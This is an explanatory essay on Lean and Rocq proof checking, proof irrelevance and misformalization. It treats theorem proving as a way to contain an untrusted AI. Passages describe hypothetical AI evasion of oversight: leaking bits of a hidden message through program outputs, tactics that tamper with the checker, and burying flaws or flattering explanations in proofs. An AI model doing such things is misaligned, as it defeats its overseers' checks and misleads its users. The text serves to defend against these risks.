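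The checker must also be the only part of the system that needs to be trusted. In the current AI provers described in *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a language model proposes a tactic or a whole proof, Lean runs it and returns a new goal or an error, and a search procedure uses the result to decide what to try next. Since the kernel rechecks the finished proof, bugs in the model or the search procedure do no harm. But a submitted Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean processes it and could tamper with the environment where the proof is checked. *SafeVerify* treats this as a separate threat because the kernel's rules don't cover it.

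Users are most likely to break the requirement to use only the verdict, because they often have good reasons to read the proof. A mathematician may want to learn a technique from it, and an AI company may want to train its next model on it. In both cases, the prover's choice of proof can affect what happens next.

### The same result without definitional irrelevance

The replacement principle fails for Rocq's traditional `Prop`, where the kernel can distinguish two proofs of the same proposition, but users still get most of the principle's benefits. *Type Classes for Mathematics in Type Theory* (Spitters and van der Weegen, 2011) describes Rocq as having a weak form of proof irrelevance, because Rocq restricts how proofs can be taken apart so that changing a proof never changes the result of a calculation with data.

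This is enough for `nextPrime`. Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.ConstructiveEpsilon* has a counterpart to `Nat.find` that also searches the natural numbers instead of reading the witness from the proof. To justify the search, the library recurses on an inductively defined proposition, much as Lean recurses on accessibility proofs. The program returns 7 for both `euclid` and `bertrand`.

Opacity gives a similar result for later theorems. A Rocq user normally ends a proof with the command `Qed`, which makes the theorem opaque. If the proof of `big_prime` ends this way, Rocq checks every later file using only the theorem's name and statement. Those files will therefore still pass if Bertrand's proof replaces Euclid's, even without a rule that makes the two proofs equal.

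Opacity doesn't help when the two proofs have different names. For this reason Spitters and van der Weegen, who built an algebra library in Rocq, avoid definitions that take proofs of algebraic laws as separate arguments. Two uses of such a definition could differ only in the proof, like the two expressions for de Bruijn's logarithm, and users would have to convert between them.

Opacity also can't replace the restrictions on producing data from proofs. In ordinary Agda, a program that returns the witness will print 11 or 7 depending on the proof, even if the type checker treats the proof as opaque. To keep the choice of proof from affecting a program's result, an Agda user has to put the proposition in `Prop` or otherwise stop programs from using its witness.

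### Programs leave more to choose

A prover that supplies a program has much more freedom, even if it also proves that the program meets its specification. Suppose the specification is "given n, return a prime greater than n". One program could always return the next prime. Another could return either the next prime or the one after it, depending on the next bit of a hidden message, and so leak one bit with every call. Both meet the specification, but in Lean they are different functions, and proof irrelevance applies only to the attached correctness proofs. A stricter specification could require the smallest prime greater than n, which would determine the output, but the program could still waste time or memory or write to a file unless the specification covered those too. In Christiano's more alarming example, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive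 AI.

### An AI that only supplies proofs

If valid proofs are interchangeable, proving theorems might be a safe job for an untrusted AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* develops this proposal as a dialogue. Alice suggests an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways its answers could influence the world. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, then limits it to a few bits of output. In her final version, the AI can only prove theorems that people chose in advance, using the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier.

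Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless, because he doesn't see how knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is provable would help protect the world from other dangerous AIs. He grants that some areas of mathematics might advance by decades. But in his own field, the theory of safe AI, he thinks most of the work is deciding which theorems to prove, and he estimates that such a machine would have advanced the field by only a week or a month. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems. Bob replies that this would again give the AI a rich channel for influencing people, who might build a future AI around a theorem with a trap in it. Under Alice's proposal, the user no longer fixes the statement, which was the first premise of the inertness argument.

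Another objection is that many useful tasks can't be stated as theorems. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Friendly AI Game* points out that a theorem prover with no information about the world can't translate a book from English into Finnish or tell someone how to make a lot of money.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* is more hopeful, though it also identifies the main obstacle as the lack of mathematical definitions for the questions people most want answered. Its list of feasible tasks includes designing software and hardware to a specification, finding security flaws and breaking cryptographic systems. One bit is not enough for these tasks. A reader of the post objected that a proof that some device is possible would not tell anyone how to build it. This is the hidden witness problem again, since building the device requires the design itself.

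The post's answer is to specify the design so precisely that only one is acceptable, for example the alphabetically first among the shortest designs that work. `Nat.find` removes the choice of witness in the same way, by returning the smallest number that satisfies the condition. Checking that no shorter design works is difficult, because a proof of this could be far too long to read. The post suggests using interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power asks a powerful prover questions that depend on random choices. Complexity theorists have shown that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take enormously long.

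Researchers are still developing this approach. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies interactive proofs with a single AI prover as an alternative to debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Debate assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, which the paper argues may not be realistic.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence is to build powerful AI systems that provably satisfy human-specified requirements, with advanced AI helping to do the verification. Even if it might not matter which proof showed that a system met its requirements, it would still matter which of the qualifying systems people built. Safety would depend on whether someone could write requirements that ruled out the dangerous ones.

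Bob's verdict of "useless" reflects a very high standard, because he wants the machine to change the fate of the world. A mathematician with a precise conjecture may want only a proof of it, and an engineer may already have a specification that a program must meet. *SafeVerify* checks submissions for a website that sets programming problems and requires proofs that the solutions are correct, and for a web app where users write verified programs with AI help.

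## When does the choice of proof still matter?

The choice among valid proofs matters if the theorem is not a proposition, or if the user does more with the proof than check it. People often want to do more. For a theorem about the existence of a prime, they may want a program that finds one, a bound on how large it can be, or an explanation of why it exists. Even someone who only wants to know whether the proof is valid usually has to run the prover's source file to find out.

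### When the proof is a program

So far, "there is a prime greater than n" has been a proposition. Someone who wants to compute with the prime can ask for a function of this type instead:

`(n : Nat) → {p : Nat // Nat.Prime p ∧ n < p}`

A function can take a number n and return a prime that programs can read, together with a proof that it is prime and greater than n. One such function follows Mathlib's proof of Euclid's theorem and returns the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Another tries n + 1, n + 2 and so on, and Bertrand's postulate guarantees that it reaches a prime by 2n.

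| n | Euclid: smallest prime factor of n! + 1 | Bertrand: first prime after n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 71 | 11 |
| 11 | 39,916,801 | 13 |

The last value in Euclid's column is so large because 11! + 1 is prime. Both functions meet the specification, and Lean can prove they differ because they disagree at 5. At n = 6 they return equal results, since the numbers match and proof irrelevance makes the certificates equal. The inertness argument assumed that replacing one proof with another changes no computed value, so it fails for such functions.

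Rocq users may not notice when their choice of proof matters, because the same tactics work for proving propositions and for constructing data. A user can state that a suitable prime exists as a proposition in `Prop`, or as a type of data whose elements contain the prime. Extraction turns a proof of the data version into a program that returns the prime without the proof that it is suitable. Each step of the proof that constructs data becomes a step of the program, so the choice of proof determines the algorithm.

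The choice of proof can affect how fast a program runs even when it doesn't affect the result. Suppose someone proves that every list of numbers has a sorted rearrangement, and the proof is kept as data so that it can be run as a program. A proof that sorts the rest of the list and then inserts the first element gives insertion sort. A proof that splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them gives merge sort. Both programs return the same list, but for a million numbers insertion sort may need about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs about 20 million.

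People who extract programs therefore often design the proof around the program they want. *Verified Program Extraction in Number Theory* (2025) does this with Euclid's theorem in Minlog, a proof assistant built for extraction. The extracted program takes a list of primes and returns a new prime, the least prime factor of a number it builds from the list. The paper words both the theorem and the proof so that extraction gives the desired program, rather than starting from a finished textbook proof.

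The wording of a proof can also hide an algorithm. Euclid explained how to take any finite list of primes and calculate a prime missing from it. Many modern retellings instead assume that some finite list contains all the primes and derive a contradiction. *Intuitionism* (2021) objects that this does not do justice to Euclid's argument, because the retelling concludes only that the primes are not finite, while Euclid's version produces a missing prime.

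### Decision procedures

Lean also stores the answers to yes-or-no questions as data. An element of `Decidable p` is either `isTrue` with a proof of `p`, or `isFalse` with a proof that `p` is false. Lean can prove that any two elements of `Decidable p` are equal. If `p` is true, for example, both must be `isTrue` with a proof of `p`, and all proofs of `p` are equal. The choice between them still matters, because they may take very different amounts of calculation to reach the answer, and some never reach it.

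The tactic `decide` proves `p` by evaluating one of these procedures and checking that the result is `isTrue`. To decide whether 1,000,003 is prime, one procedure could try every smaller number above 1 as a divisor, which takes about a million divisions. Another could stop at the square root, after about a thousand divisions. A third could get its answer from the axiom `Classical.choice`, but then `decide` fails because evaluation stops at the axiom.

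The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes some less obvious failures. Evaluation can get stuck on a decision procedure built with rewriting tactics, because these leave casts behind. It may also fail on procedures that recurse on accessibility proofs. Replacing one decision procedure with another can therefore break a later file, even though every theorem about the answer remains true.

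### Mining a proof for numbers

A proof of a proposition can contain numerical information that the statement leaves out. For example, the theorem that there are infinitely many primes doesn't specify how many there are below a billion, but each proof of it implies something about that number.

As part of a Lean project, *Different Proofs* presents Christian Goldbach's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof uses the Fermat numbers 2^(2^k) + 1, which begin 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. No two of them share a prime factor, so each one contributes a new prime. The sixth is 2³² + 1, or 4,294,967,297, so there are at least six primes up to that number. Bertrand's postulate also proves the theorem, since it gives a prime greater than 2^j and at most 2^(j+1) for every j. Taking j from 0 to 31 gives at least 32 primes up to 2³². Both estimates are far below the actual number of primes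 up to 2³², which is 203,280,221, but the one from Bertrand's postulate is better.

Proof mining, a branch of mathematical logic that grew out of Georg Kreisel's work in the 1950s, aims to extract such information from proofs systematically. Kohlenbach (2022), in *Kreisel's 'shift of emphasis' and contemporary proof mining*, quotes Kreisel's view that validity is "only a small part of the significant knowledge contained in the proof". The inertness argument depends on the assumption that nobody reads the proof or feeds it to another program, but proof mining requires someone to do so.

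Roth's theorem, on approximating numbers by fractions, is a well-known case. Every irrational number α has infinitely many fractions p/q within 1/q² of it. Klaus Roth proved in 1955 that if α is algebraic (a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients), then only finitely many fractions come within the slightly smaller distance 1/q^(2+ε), for any ε > 0. *Re: Intuitionism, Godel*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, points out that mathematicians have bounds on how many of these fractions there are, but not on how large their denominators can be.

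It may seem odd that a proof can limit the number of exceptions without limiting their size. Kohlenbach (2016), in *Proof Mining*, explains the logic behind this with a simpler statement: there is a number y such that, if any number has property P, then y has it. The statement is true for every P, but no algorithm can find y in every case, because it could then decide whether any program stops. Still, two guesses are always enough:

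1. Guess 0. If this is wrong, then some number b has property P and 0 does not.
2. Once someone supplies b, guess b. This is right, because b has property P.

Jacques Herbrand proved in 1930 that any proof of such a statement in pure logic yields a finite list of guesses like this, where each guess may use the counterexamples to earlier ones. The list may differ depending on which proof is used.

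For Roth's theorem, a guess is a number meant to exceed every exceptional denominator, and a counterexample is a larger exceptional denominator. Exceptional denominators must be far apart, so if the guesses grow slowly enough, only a few exceptions fit below each guess, and adding these up bounds the total number of exceptions. Kreisel suggested this method. Luckhardt's *Herbrand-Analysen zweier Beweise des Satzes von Roth* (1989) applies it to Roth's own proof and a later one by Esnault and Viehweg.

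Harold Davenport and Roth had published an exponential bound in 1955. From the proof by Esnault and Viehweg, Luckhardt got a polynomial one. (Bombieri and van der Poorten found a polynomial bound independently.) Kohlenbach gives Luckhardt's result as follows. If α solves an equation of degree d and none of lower degree, the number of exceptional denominators is less than

`(7/3) · ε⁻¹ · log N  +  6000 · ε⁻⁵ · (log d)² · log(50 · ε⁻² · log d)`

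where N depends on the size of α and of the coefficients in its equation. For the cube root of 2 and ε = 1/2, the second term is about 1.25 million and the first is negligible. For a number of degree 9, the second term is about 5.6 million. These are generous limits, but they are definite numbers, and Roth's theorem as stated gives none.

Proofs also differ in how easy it is to extract numerical bounds from them. Among the polynomials of degree at most n, exactly one comes closest to a given continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. Kohlenbach analysed two proofs of this to find how close a polynomial's error must be to the smallest possible error to guarantee that the polynomial is close to the best one. Sipoş (2019) explains in *Bounds on strong unicity for Chebyshev approximation with bounded coefficients* that both proofs depend on the same difficult theorem. The standard proof,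 by de la Vallée Poussin, is conceptually simpler, but a lesser-known one by Young was much easier to analyse because it uses the theorem in a way that lets the analyst bypass the theorem's proof.

Even when someone mines a proof for a numerical bound, the choice of proof doesn't matter for some lemmas. Kreisel noticed that one can ignore the proof of any lemma that only claims something about all numbers, such as an algebraic identity. The bound depends on the lemma being true but not on how it is proved, so an untrusted prover could supply any valid proof without changing the bound.

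The method still produces new results. *Quantitative sub-ballisticity of self-avoiding walk on ℤ^d* (2026) concerns random paths on a grid that never visit the same point twice. An earlier theorem established that such paths spread out more slowly than linearly in their length, but it gave no rate. The 2026 paper obtains a quantitative version, partly by studying the logical structure of the earlier proof, which would have been impossible if only a checker's "accepted" had been available. The final argument is in ordinary mathematical language because the logical tools are usually no longer needed once there is a bound.

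### Proofs that people read

*Infinitude of Primes*, from the same Lean project as Goldbach's proof above, states the infinitude of primes once, as a member of `Prop`, and begins with Euclid's proof. The project then proves the theorem by other methods, although Euclid's proof is enough for the kernel to accept it.

Mathematicians collect proofs that there are infinitely many primes because different proofs explain different things. Euclid's needs only the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Leonhard Euler's proof of 1737 uses the fact that each number factors into primes in only one way, and derives the theorem from the fact that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Euler's proof came some two thousand years after Euclid's, so it was of no use to a reader who only wanted to know whether the theorem was true. But according to the notes *The Infinitude of the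 Primes*, its unexpected link between primes and calculus could count as the start of analytic number theory.

The choice of proof also matters in practice. Later proofs can reuse the general lemmas in a proof, but may find nothing to reuse in one that works through thousands of special cases. A long proof takes more memory and time to check, and if the user sets a time limit, a valid proof that exceeds it can't be used. Readable proofs are also easier for a library's maintainers to repair when a definition changes.

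Whether the choice of proof matters depends on what the proof is for. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, lean-eval, accepts any correct solution that passes its automatic checks and, according to its introduction, doesn't try to measure whether code is readable or reusable. A score there is evidence that a system can find proofs, but weak evidence that anyone would want those proofs in a library.

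A submitted proof can also mislead readers, because the kernel does not check the names, comments and English explanation that usually come with it. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion opened by Rute (2025), Timothy Chow distinguished between kinds of adversary, from a government with almost unlimited resources to a person who refuses to admit a mistake. He listed separately an AI model that has no malicious intent but is "good at smooth talking" and at exploiting subtle bugs. Kevin Buzzard doubted that better guidance would help the amateurs who most needed it, because they would believe a language model trained to flatter them.

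Such a reader may never make the check. A confident comment that a definition is "the usual one" might persuade someone not to compare it with their own, and then the kernel will have verified a different theorem from the one they had in mind. Deleting the comments and renaming the variables removes the easiest ways to influence a reader, but the prover can still convey a message through its choice of lemmas. Someone who takes Christiano's evil genie seriously would have to leave the proof unread. For most mathematicians this would defeat the purpose, so they accept the influence, as they do with proofs by colleagues.

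### A Lean source file is a program

In the inertness argument, the submission was a proof term. In practice, users nearly always receive a source file, and Lean has to run parts of it to get the term. Tactics are programs, and users can write new ones in the Lean language. A file can define a tactic on one line and run it on the next.

The kernel checks any term a tactic produces, but a tactic can do more than produce a term. The Lean Language Reference warns that tactics and similar code can perform arbitrary actions, and that building a determined attacker's library without protection can compromise the computer, "after which no further meaningful checks are possible". Two files can therefore produce the same proof term but have different effects on the machine that checks them.

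Running the file breaks the premise that the user acts only on the verdict, because the user has already run the prover's program to get that verdict. If the program gets control of the machine, the other premises could fail too, since it might alter the user's copy of the statement, the report of which axioms the proof uses, or the checker itself.

Lean's manual recommends different precautions for honest and malicious submissions. Honest submissions are attempts at a valid proof, though they may contain mistakes and bugs. Malicious ones are attempts to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, which is a precaution and implies nothing about what any particular AI system wants. An earlier version of the page gave proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards as its examples of high-risk situations, and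 the current version adds "unaligned AI".

For honest work, checking the tick marks in the editor and the list of axioms is enough. A tool called lean4checker goes further by taking the proofs Lean stored in a compiled file and running them through the kernel again. This catches code that slipped an unchecked theorem into Lean's records. But lean4checker works only if the compiled file has a valid format, and a malicious program could have corrupted it. It also offers no protection while the source file is being built.

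A bug that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 shows why it helps to run the kernel in a separate process from the prover's programs. According to the *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* release notes in the Lean Language Reference, Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The notes add that a program in that position already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

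### Exporting the proof and checking it elsewhere

The remedy is to run the submission once, in isolation, and keep only the proof it produces. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for this. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, originally built it for the AIMO competitions, where language models submit proofs in Lean. A check goes as follows:

1. The requester writes a file called the challenge, which states the theorem and has the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. A separate configuration file lists the theorems to check and the axioms that the requester permits. The prover submits a solution file with the same theorem and an actual proof.
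2. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the submitted programs can read files but can write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder.
3. Also in a sandbox, an export program turns the compiled result into a plain data file of declarations and proof terms. Comparator builds and exports the challenge in the same way.
4. Comparator compares the two exports. The theorem must have the same statement in both, and so must every definition on which the statement depends. The earlier file that redefined addition as multiplication would fail here.
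5. It checks that the proof uses no axiom outside the permitted list. When Rute proposed a tool of this kind in May 2025, he wanted it to do this without relying on the `#print axioms` command, which is part of Lean's user interface and could have bugs.
6. It sends the exported declarations through Lean's kernel, which checks them from the beginning. The requester can also turn on the independent checker nanoda, and a false proof would then have to get past both.

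The export contains the terms that the tactics produced but not the tactics, so the submission can't run any code after step 3. Comparator avoids opening the compiled files directly because Lean loads such files straight into memory, where a maliciously corrupted file could do harm. The kernel runs in the same process as Comparator, but at that point it handles only data. According to the documentation, the worst a maliciously crafted proof term could then do is make the kernel accept something false, which could also happen if the kernel ran in a separate process.

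The procedure works only if the requester follows it from the start. Opening the solution in an editor first may run a program that alters the challenge file, and Comparator would then check the wrong theorem. The challenge's imports and the project's build settings must also come from someone the requester trusts. The Lean leaderboard enforces a similar division in its workspaces, where solvers write their own submission files and leave the challenge, configuration and build settings unchanged.

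A requester who uses Comparator has to trust the sandbox instead of the submission. The recommended command for running Comparator includes an extra restriction because the sandbox program had a known vulnerability, which Linux 7.1 was due to fix. A cautious requester can avoid relying on the sandbox by building the solution on another machine and copying over the compiled files. The requester must still trust Comparator's own code, Lean's logic and at least one of the kernels, and must have written the right statement.

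Comparator can also check challenges that leave both a definition and a proof blank, in which case the solver is again choosing data. In the documentation's example, the solver must define a number called `large` and prove that 37 is less than `large`. Either 38 or a million would pass.

Another of its examples asks whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The challenge asks the solver to fill in a proposition and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The requester expects `True` or `False`, but the solver can fill in the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence by reflexivity, since every statement is equivalent to itself. The types match, the proof uses only permitted axioms, and the kernel correctly accepts it. Lean's developers therefore require a further check of the proposition the solver filled in, by a person if necessary.

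## What if the theorem statement does not say what was meant?

Comparator can confirm that a prover has proved the requester's statement, but it can't check whether the statement says what the requester meant. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended claim is called a misformalization. A proof of such a statement can pass every check described so far, leaving the requester with a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

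Suppose someone wants to state that for every number n there is a prime greater than n, and writes this:

`∀ n : Nat, ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p`

In words, for every n there is a p such that, if p > n, then p is prime. This looks like the theorem about primes, but p = 0 satisfies it for every n. No natural number is less than 0, so the condition `0 > n` is always false, and an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. The whole proof fits on one line:

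`fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩`

The intended statement has "and" where this one has "if … then":

`∀ n : Nat, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p`

Here 0 fails because p must be greater than n. The kernel can't warn the author about the difference, because both formulas are valid types and neither records what the author meant.

A better proof would not fix the faulty statement. An honest prover could use Euclid's argument and supply a real prime above n each time, but by proof irrelevance, that proof is equal to the one that uses 0. Someone would still have to correct the statement and prove it again.

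### Common mistakes

Putting quantifiers in the wrong order can also make a statement trivial. A function f is bounded if a single number C is at least as large as all its values, which in Lean is `∃ C, ∀ n, f n ≤ C`. If the author writes `∀ n, ∃ C, f n ≤ C` instead, C can depend on n, and choosing C = f(n) proves the statement for any function, even one that grows without limit, such as n².

A theorem's hypotheses can contradict each other. Suppose someone stating a theorem about a triangle with sides a, b and c reverses the triangle inequalities, so that the hypotheses are a + b < c, b + c < a and c + a < b. Adding them gives 2(a + b + c) < a + b + c, which is impossible for positive lengths. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem could conclude that every such triangle has area 7, and the kernel would accept it. Rute mentions a less visible version of this mistake, in which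 the inconsistent assumptions are in variables declared before the theorem.

Lean's conventions can also change what a formula means. Division in Lean has to return a value for every input, and Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0. This causes no contradiction, because the usual laws of division require a nonzero denominator. But "there is a real number x with 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics and true in Lean, where x = 0 is a solution. To express the ordinary meaning, the author has to add the condition x ≠ 0. Similarly, 3 − 5 is 0 when subtracting natural numbers.

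Finally, a correct-looking formula can use a definition that means something else. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (January 2026), Freeman asked the Lean community about a claimed proof concerning the equations of fluid flow. Rute replied that one of the claimant's files seemed to use the sup norm where the claimant had meant the L² norm. The sup norm measures a vector's size by its largest component, and the L² norm by the square root of the sum of its squared components. For the vector (3, 4, 0), they give 4 and 5. A theorem about one need not hold for the other, even if the formula looks the same.

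### When the prover writes the definitions

A theorem statement includes the definitions it depends on, as in the earlier file that redefined addition, and proof irrelevance does not protect against a bad definition. `Nat.Prime` has the type `Nat → Prop`, which belongs to `Type`, so a definition of "prime" is data. Two definitions that disagree about whether 0 is prime are provably different.

A prover that also writes the definitions can still influence what is proved, because it can choose definitions that make the theorem easy and then prove it correctly. This can happen without bad intent, for instance when a user asks a language model to "formalize and prove" a claim and the model's first definition happens to be trivial to satisfy.

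The discussion that Freeman started turned up such a definition. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can break down. Tomas Skrivan looked at the Lean version of this problem that the claimant was using, which came from a public repository of Millennium Prize statements. Skrivan remembered the repository as mostly AI-generated, and he and Mirek Olšák soon found that neither of the problem's two possible answers could be true:

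1. Each solution included a real number T, the time until which it lasted. A solution counted as lasting forever only if T was infinite. No real number is infinite, so no solution could last forever.
2. A breakdown required, in effect, a solution that no other solution outlasts. But Olšák could take any solution, add 1 to T, and replace the region of space containing the fluid with the empty set. The equations then hold at every point of the region, because there are no points. So every solution could be outlasted, and no breakdown was possible.

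The repository's author had given the region a default value, apparently thinking that this made it constant, but Lean users can override a default. Olšák proved both results in a few lines each. He posted the proofs as his "full end-to-end Lean solution" and invited readers to invest in his AI company, if he had one.

The statement also joined the two answers with "or", a problem that better definitions would not have solved. If the answers are opposites, as Olšák expected, the statement is true by excluded middle, and proving it requires no knowledge of fluids. Skrivan remarked that the real question was which side of the "or" the proof would use. Lean treats a proof of the "or" from the left side as equal to one from the right side, so a theorem of this form can't record the answer. The two answers have to be separate statements, and the prover has to prove one of them.

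Skrivan worried that an AI might find a flaw like this and hide it in the middle of a long, plausible proof. Rute was less concerned about famous problems, because the community would examine any claimed solution closely. He worried more about minor theorems that nobody would examine.

### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, produced by about 10,000 AI agents, along with a version in Lean. The dispute that followed was partly about credit and partly about whether the theorem answered the intended question, though the Lean statement doesn't seem to have caused the second disagreement.

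The Clay Institute's official text, written by the Princeton mathematician Charles Fefferman, accepts any of four theorems, labelled A to D. A and C concern fluid filling all of space, and B and D concern fluid whose motion repeats periodically in space. Simplified, A and C are:

- **A:** for every smooth initial motion, with no outside force, a smooth solution exists for all time.
- **C:** for some smooth initial motion and some smooth outside force, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.

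A and C are both true if fluids can break down only under an outside force, so C is not the opposite of A. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes its Lean files as proving C and D for every positive viscosity (the fluid's internal friction). In the construction described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion. A shrinking, stretching vortex then spins faster and faster, reaching infinite speed in a finite time while the total energy stays finite.

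C allows a force but requires it to be smooth. One could pick any motion that becomes infinitely fast and calculate the force needed to produce it, but that force would normally become infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the general strategy over several years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they built up a singularity from infinitely many layers, but combining the layers gave a force that was too rough to qualify.

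OpenAI holds that C and D resolve the prize problem, though it does not intend to claim the prize. Fefferman, who wrote the text that the theorem has to match, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The Clay Institute was more guarded, commenting on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried" (Hindustan Times, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*). The Clay Institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone, but said only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved".

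The opposing view is based on what mathematicians meant by the problem. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that most experts write it without a force because they assumed that the force did not affect whether a breakdown could occur. The lecture notes *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), from a talk that Javier Gómez-Serrano gave before the announcement, also introduce the question without a force, as one about what happens to a fluid given smooth initial data. Scientific American concluded that OpenAI had solved the problem as written, but that some mathematicians might call this a loophole, since the method depends on the force and might not work without it. In mid-October, The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reported that mathematicians still disagreed about whether the problem was solved, and that experts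 in fluid dynamics found the proof difficult to read.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that community members had run the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it had passed. He thought the remaining distrust was mainly about the ethics of AI companies. But more checkers can only add confidence that OpenAI proved C and D. People still have to settle, by reading and argument, whether the problem in Fefferman's text is the one mathematicians cared about.

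A different theorem could make the disagreement unimportant. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force, a result Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. It would refute the claim that unforced flows always stay smooth, and also give the kind of breakdown the prize text asks for, since a force of zero is smooth. But a key step depends on numerical data that the two had not released with the paper, so nobody could yet check the result fully, according to Hindustan Times.

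### A verified program with an unverified part

In software, the theorem statement is the specification, and it can be correct but incomplete. An example is lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the widely used zlib compression library, which ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

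That guarantee is useful, but on its own it would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged. Other lean-zip proofs cover the compression format, but neither they nor the round-trip theorem covers the code that opens ZIP archives.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a spring 2026 attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent Claude would not know the code had been verified, then told Claude to look for flaws. Claude mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the compiled application code, but it found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered.

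One was a denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker crash the program. A ZIP archive records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip's archive reader used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file could record a size of several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes, and the reader would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the recorded size with the actual size of the file. A specification could have required the reader to reject an archive whose recorded size is too large, but lean-zip had no theorems about its archive reader.

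The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine could represent, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space. A more complete specification of lean-zip would not have prevented this, because proofs about a Lean program assume that the runtime executes it correctly.

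### How often are formal statements wrong?

Researchers had used the miniF2F benchmark for years to compare AI provers. It consists of 488 competition-style problems, each stated in English and in Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared the two versions and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. Some were outright errors, and others were simplifications that made the Lean problem easier than the English one.

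They also tested how this affects an AI system that starts from the problem in English. One model translated the problem into Lean, another proved the translation, and the system got credit only if the result matched the original question. The best combination succeeded on about 36 percent of the problems. The best published scores were 97 percent for translation and 69 percent for proof, which would give about 67 percent if the steps were independent. With a corrected version of the benchmark, the best combination reached 70 percent. These figures come from one collection of contest problems, so they don't give an error rate for a library like Mathlib, where other people read and reuse the definitions.

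### Testing a statement

An easy way to find mistakes is to prove consequences that a correct definition must have. For a definition of "prime", one can prove that 2, 3 and 5 are prime and that 0, 1 and 4 are not. For the triangle theorem, one can try to show that a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 satisfies the hypotheses. It doesn't, which reveals the reversed inequalities. For the flawed Navier–Stokes statement, one can test a fluid at rest with no force acting on it. It stays at rest forever, so it should count as a smooth solution for all time, but Olšák had proved that nothing counted as one under that statement. An AI prover can help by trying to derive `False` from the hypotheses, or by trying to prove the statement, since a suspiciously quick proof can be a sign of a mistake.

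Another test is to have two people formalize the same claim separately and then prove that their versions are equivalent. This works well for definitions but can mislead for finished theorems, because any two true propositions are equivalent. The faulty prime statement and the correct one are both true, so Lean can prove that each implies the other. The difference appears if one replaces "is prime" with an arbitrary property Q:

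| Version | If no number has property Q |
|---|---|
| `∃ p, p > n → Q p` | True, with p = 0 |
| `∃ p, p > n ∧ Q p` | False |

The two forms are therefore not equivalent in general, and someone who tried to prove that they were would find the mistake.

Authors can also use definitions from Mathlib instead of writing their own. Many people have already read those definitions and proved theorems with them, so a mistake would probably have caused trouble. The Riemann Hypothesis itself is stated in Mathlib, where people could scrutinize the statement before anyone claimed a proof. For many other open problems, the library still lacks the necessary definitions. In the discussion that Rute opened, Joseph Myers pointed out that Google DeepMind's collection of formalized conjectures had more than 4,000 lines of supporting files that were not yet in Mathlib. He wanted more of these definitions moved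 there, with enough basic theorems about each one to show that it meant what its author intended. Yaël Dillies was already writing such theorems for random graphs and planar graphs, which appear in many of the problems.

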